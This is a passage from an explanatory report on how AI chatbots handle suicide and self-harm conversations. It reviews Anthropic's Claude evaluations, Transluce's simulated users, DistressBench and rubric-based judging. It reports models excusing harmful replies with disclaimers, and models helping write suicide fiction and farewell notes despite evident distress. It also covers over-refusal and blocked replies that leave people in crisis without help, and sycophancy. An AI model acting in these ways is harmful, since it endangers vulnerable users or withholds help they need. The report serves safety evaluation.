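The only evidence specific to self-harm in the five papers is the response from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which contained method information, and the simulated messages from the 14-billion-parameter model, which did not. Pathmanathan and Huang's training data included self-harm prompts, but their main safety results, like those of Yong and Bach and of Mao and colleagues, combine many kinds of harm.

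The prompts also differ from the conversations in the earlier cases. Most are single requests from benchmarks, written to be obviously harmful or to disguise a harmful request. Neither self-harm example involves a user who says they want to die and then asks something that sounds more innocent. No one in these studies talks to a model for months, as Adam did. With a few exceptions, such as the full DeepSeek-R1, the models are small enough for a university team to run. None of the five papers examines reasoning traces from a model that OpenAI used in ChatGPT.

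The researchers describe no trace in which a model argues that method information would protect the user. The models instead cite a harmless purpose or the supposed effect of a disclaimer, or give almost no reason. The closest thing to an argument from safety is self-defence, which Yong and Bach's instructions to GPT-5 list among the excuses to look for. But self-defence is protection from another person, which is different from telling someone who plans to injure themselves how to do less damage.

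This absence is weak evidence that models don't reason this way, because the benchmarks include few requests where they could. Someone who asks how to steal card details or spread hatred is a danger to other people, so a model can't easily claim that answering keeps the user safe. When the request is about self-harm, the person asking is the one at risk, and harm reduction becomes an obvious justification for answering. To find out whether reasoning models use it, researchers would need traces from conversations in which a user states an intent to self-harm and then asks how to do it more safely.

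## Anthropic's and Transluce's tests of newer models

The research on reasoning traces mostly used small open models and combined many kinds of harm. Other researchers have tested the chatbots people actually use, in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Their results suggest that newer models rarely encourage suicide outright. The models do worse when a dangerous request looks like an ordinary writing task, or when they detect a crisis and have to respond to it.

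### Anthropic's tests of Claude

In December 2025, Anthropic described how it tests its Claude models on suicide and self-harm. It ran the tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude normally receives before a conversation.

One test uses single messages in three groups. Some carry a clear risk, such as a request for methods from a person in crisis. Others are harmless, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. The rest are ambiguous and involve fiction, research or indirect signs of distress. A second test covers longer conversations. The table gives Anthropic's published results, with the oldest model first.

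| Test | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reply to a message with clear risk | 97.2% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 0% | 0% | 0.075% | 0.075% |
| Appropriate behaviour in a longer conversation | 56% | Not given | 78% | 86% |
| Recovery of a conversation already under way | 36% | Not given | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 were only 1.4 points apart in safety on single messages but 30 points apart in longer conversations, so testing only single messages would have revealed little wrong with Opus 4.1.

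In an older study, Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. HealthDay (2025) reports that the chatbots generally did well on questions that clinicians rated as very high or very low risk. But this study didn't include longer conversations either. PsyPost adds that a chatbot might have refused because of a single word in the question, without understanding the danger.

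Anthropic published no score for the ambiguous messages, which include requests for fiction and research, so the results don't show how often Claude accepts a safety rationale. The scores for longer conversations don't measure method information separately, because Anthropic checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers help without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and sharing too much. Opus 4.5 failed in 14% of scenarios, and some of those failures may have been excessive caution.

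The recovery test comes closest to the failure that OpenAI acknowledged in long conversations. Anthropic took real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through its feedback button, some of which older Claude models had handled badly. The newer model had to continue from the middle of the conversation, with the older model's replies presented as its own, which makes it harder to change direction. Opus 4.1 recovered about a third of the time and Opus 4.5 nine times in ten. Anthropic notes that the test doesn't measure how often conversations with Claude go wrong in the first place.

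Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, and the models ranked in the opposite order. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. It attributes the result to a trade-off between warmth and pushback, and says Haiku's pushback can feel excessive. A model could correct course well in a conversation about suicide and still be too agreeable elsewhere, including in the friendly exchanges that may come before a disclosure.

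Claude's website adds a protection that these scores don't measure. A classifier looks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, then displays a banner with ways to reach human support. This works well for fictional requests because the person sees an offer of help even if Claude treats the request as a story, but the banner doesn't remove method information from Claude's reply.

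Anthropic wrote the tests and decided what counted as an appropriate reply, so outside checks matter. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and kept to this response when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. Common Sense Media still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because it often misjudges when to inform, listen or refer someone to help.

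### Transluce's simulated users

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, ran a much larger test covering several developers. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The test measured 14 behaviours related to mental health. Digital Trends reports that it covered 77 model variants, which works out at about 650 conversations each.

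To make the simulated users behave more like real ones, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. These patterns are a better basis for simulated users than a script from a campaign group. However, the companies being tested chose what to pass on, and outsiders can't compare the patterns with the original chats. Google also worked with the researchers.

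Transluce found that current chatbots almost never explicitly encourage suicide. Digital Trends reports that when a crisis is obvious, chatbots such as ChatGPT consistently direct people to friends, family or outside support. This differs greatly from the conduct alleged in Zane Shamblin's case. The coverage also says that older models failed in up to 82% of simulated chats, but that figure is for reinforcing delusions, not for suicide.

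A variant that "almost never" gives encouragement in a simulation could still cause harm. If it gave none in 650 conversations, its true rate could be as high as about one in 200. OpenAI estimates that roughly 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in ChatGPT. One failure per 10,000 of those people would affect about 120 a week.

The other main finding was that most models were too willing to help with suicide-related creative writing, farewell notes and similar tasks, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some also helped with practical preparations for death. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task". During the research, a friend showed her fiction that Claude had been writing about the friend's own suicide, which included a prediction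 of how Schwettmann would react.

Adam Raine allegedly used fiction as cover for a practical question, so a chatbot could have protected him by leaving out the practical details. But when the story is about the user's own death, the request itself is the warning sign. A farewell note may contain no method information, so leaving out methods doesn't address the risk to the person who asked for it.

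Refusing every such request would also be a poor answer. People write about despair to understand it, and some will show a chatbot a poem they would never show a relative. A chatbot can decline to write the note but still ask whether the character's feelings are the user's own and keep talking about them. OpenAI's rules already require something similar when a user in distress asks an ordinary shopping question.

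Transluce also found that models increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply, for example by urging someone to seek support and then supplying the material they asked for. Axios counts this as progress, because older models were more likely to produce the harmful content with no safety message. These mixed replies also resemble the "warning" pattern that Mao and colleagues found in reasoning traces.

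Neither news report gives a rate for help with writing tasks or explains how Transluce judged the replies. The judging matters most for this finding because people can disagree about when distress "should have been apparent". Explicit encouragement is easier to recognise, so the good news about it is probably more reliable than the bad news about writing tasks.

Chinese models did worse overall, according to Digital Trends. They reinforced delusions more often and rarely directed users to other people. The American developers welcomed the study in general terms. OpenAI said the study "shows encouraging progress" and that more work was under way. Google said Gemini continues to improve, and Anthropic pointed to its training and its crisis classifiers. In the statements Axios quotes, no developer directly addresses the finding about creative writing.

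Mpathic, a Seattle company, worked with clinicians to evaluate six major models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide, but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

A model can avoid every dangerous answer and still leave a suicidal person without useful help. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) measured this for 25 models. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Of these, 299 had one user message and the rest had three to five.

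Each conversation has its own list of criteria, each weighted from 1 to 20 by importance. A model's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A reply that meets criteria weighted 20 and 10 but misses another weighted 10 would score 75%. Three language models judge each reply by majority vote, and they agreed with the clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other.

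The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model 71.4%. The table gives the median and best scores for each type of criterion.

| What the criteria ask for | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Respond with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give resources the person can use | 70.3% | 86.6% |
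| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models are much better at holding back than at helping. They also do about the same when the danger is more urgent, with an average score of 70.0% when the user was planning to act and 71.9% when the user was already acting.

The last row is less alarming than it looks. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* describes the disclaimer as a statement that the chatbot is not a therapist. The software that drafted the criteria included a disclaimer criterion for every conversation, and clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply met it. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a reply that says the chatbot is not a therapist and then gives a helpline number is a violation, so a model that follows its developer's rules could lose points here.

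TIME first reported the research. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, summarises it as showing that chatbots spot distress well but often fail to refer people to resources. UA.News wrote that in about 35% of the test dialogues the models recognised distress but offered no useful resources, wording that the study doesn't support.

Rein and colleagues looked only at conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of those, it missed at least one resource that the clinicians had specified. It might have named a general crisis line, for example, when they wanted a particular service or safety step. The researchers then examined 200 of these incomplete replies, along with the conversations that led to them:

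| What the conversation offered | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help | 94.5% |
| A route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service by name | 77.0% |
| No route to human help | 5.5% |

Multiplying 35.3% by 5.5% gives an estimate of about 2%. That means roughly one in 50 conversations in which the model fully recognised a crisis included no route to human help, rather than one in three. The smaller figure is still serious. In about a fifth of the longer conversations in the sample, the model mentioned help earlier but left it out of the final reply, which could be the one a person acts on.

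The researchers also tested whether models failed to give this help because they couldn't recognise a better reply. They showed each of 22 models one of its own incomplete replies beside a reply that met the missing criterion. The models usually preferred their own, though when told the criterion, they could nearly always tell which reply met it. In their explanations, the models defended leaving out resources in 39.4% of cases. These judgements of finished replies don't show why the models wrote the incomplete ones, but they suggest that many models have learned a different standard from the clinicians', which better detection of distress would not fix.

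Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, which may partly explain why Muse Spark 1.2 ranks first overall. It holds most of the best scores in the table, but its typical reply runs to 747 words, which someone in crisis may not read. After an adjustment for length, it falls to seventh. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are only weakly related to clinicians' overall judgement of a reply, and that simulated conversations can't show what happens to real people.

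### Separating a warning from usable detail

The tests so far measure different things, and none of them measures method information separately. Doing so requires a judge to distinguish a warning from a usable detail, even when both appear in the same paragraph. A single label of "safe" or "unsafe" helps little with this.

Consider four replies to someone who has said that they want to die and then asks about a lethal amount.

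| Reply | Refuses? | Refers to help? | Gives usable detail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and stops | Yes | No | No |
| Declines, asks about suicide and offers help | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives the amount as a limit, with a crisis line | No | Yes | Yes |
| Warns that any amount may be dangerous and urges emergency help | No | Yes | No |

A test that passes only refusals would fail both of the last two replies, although only one is dangerous, and a test that passes any reply with a referral would pass the dangerous one. That reply, which gives both the amount and the crisis line, is the typical answer under a safety rationale. Judges can easily misgrade it because its protective language is genuine.

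*Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell these replies apart. The team, mostly at the Chinese technology company Tencent, used language models to help write 3,489 test prompts on many kinds of harm. Each prompt has its own rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about particular dangers. Each question has exemptions for content that a judge must not count as unsafe. A reply fails if it triggers any question and no exemption applies.

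One published rubric covers replies to a request for a suicide method that claims an academic purpose. It has separate checks for instructions, lethal amounts, help with planning, and encouragement. A general statement that any amount is extremely dangerous passes, as does a description of symptoms that warns of the risk without giving lethal values. A reply fails if it gives a lethal figure, which a suicidal person could treat as a target, and the rubric makes no exception for figures that come with a caution.

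The method made automated judging more accurate. Three human experts labelled 236 replies covering many kinds of harm. The main judge agreed with the experts 87.29% of the time when given a generic instruction to label each reply safe or unsafe, and 95.34% of the time when given the rubrics, a difference of 19 replies. With the rubrics, different judges also agreed with one another more often. Li and colleagues don't report this comparison for suicide alone, where it may be harder to tell a warning from a detail.

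The suicide rubric still has gaps. It exempts general safety education that contains no procedure, but a general warning can tell a suicidal person what is dangerous, which may be all they wanted to know. A judge would need to consider what the person had said earlier as well as how general the warning was.

A combined score can also hide a weakness on suicide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M3 had similar overall rates of unsafe replies, between 18.6% and 20.9%, but for suicide, self-harm and dangerous health behaviour, DeepSeek's rate was 20.1% and Kimi's was 13.0%. Li and colleagues tested the models without the filters that a company might add to a finished product, so these rates don't apply to the apps.

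Li and colleagues count a whole conversation as unsafe if any reply is unsafe, while Rein and colleagues grade only the final reply. That makes sense for measuring support, but a model could give someone method information early on, finish with a careful referral and still score well.

### What refusing too much costs

A chatbot can avoid giving method information by refusing everything, so Li and colleagues score usefulness separately, from 0 to 3. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had consistently low rates of unsafe replies, but most of its usefulness scores were below 1.5. The researchers suspect that part of its apparent safety comes from blanket refusal. Llama-3.1-8B also scored low on usefulness, averaging 1.43, but it gave unsafe replies 41% of the time.

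Even this scale doesn't fit a suicidal user well. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with valuable information or alternatives scores 2, and only a reply that doesn't decline can score 3. The best answer to someone who wants to die and asks for a method would decline to give it and help them reach another person. Because it declines, that answer can score at most 2 for usefulness, even though it may help the person more than anything else they hear that day.

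A needless refusal usually delays a researcher or a nurse while they look elsewhere. Anthropic's figures suggest that Claude refuses no more than about one harmless request in 1,300, although real requests may be less clearly harmless than the test messages. A refusal is worse for someone who has already hurt themselves and needs to know whether to go to hospital, or who has finally told somebody how they feel. Rein and colleagues cite evidence that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help.

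In their own test, one model, as its provider served it, returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. A filter blocked its replies in 34.2% of conversations in the escalating distress category, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counted only refusals would have scored all of these empty responses as passes.
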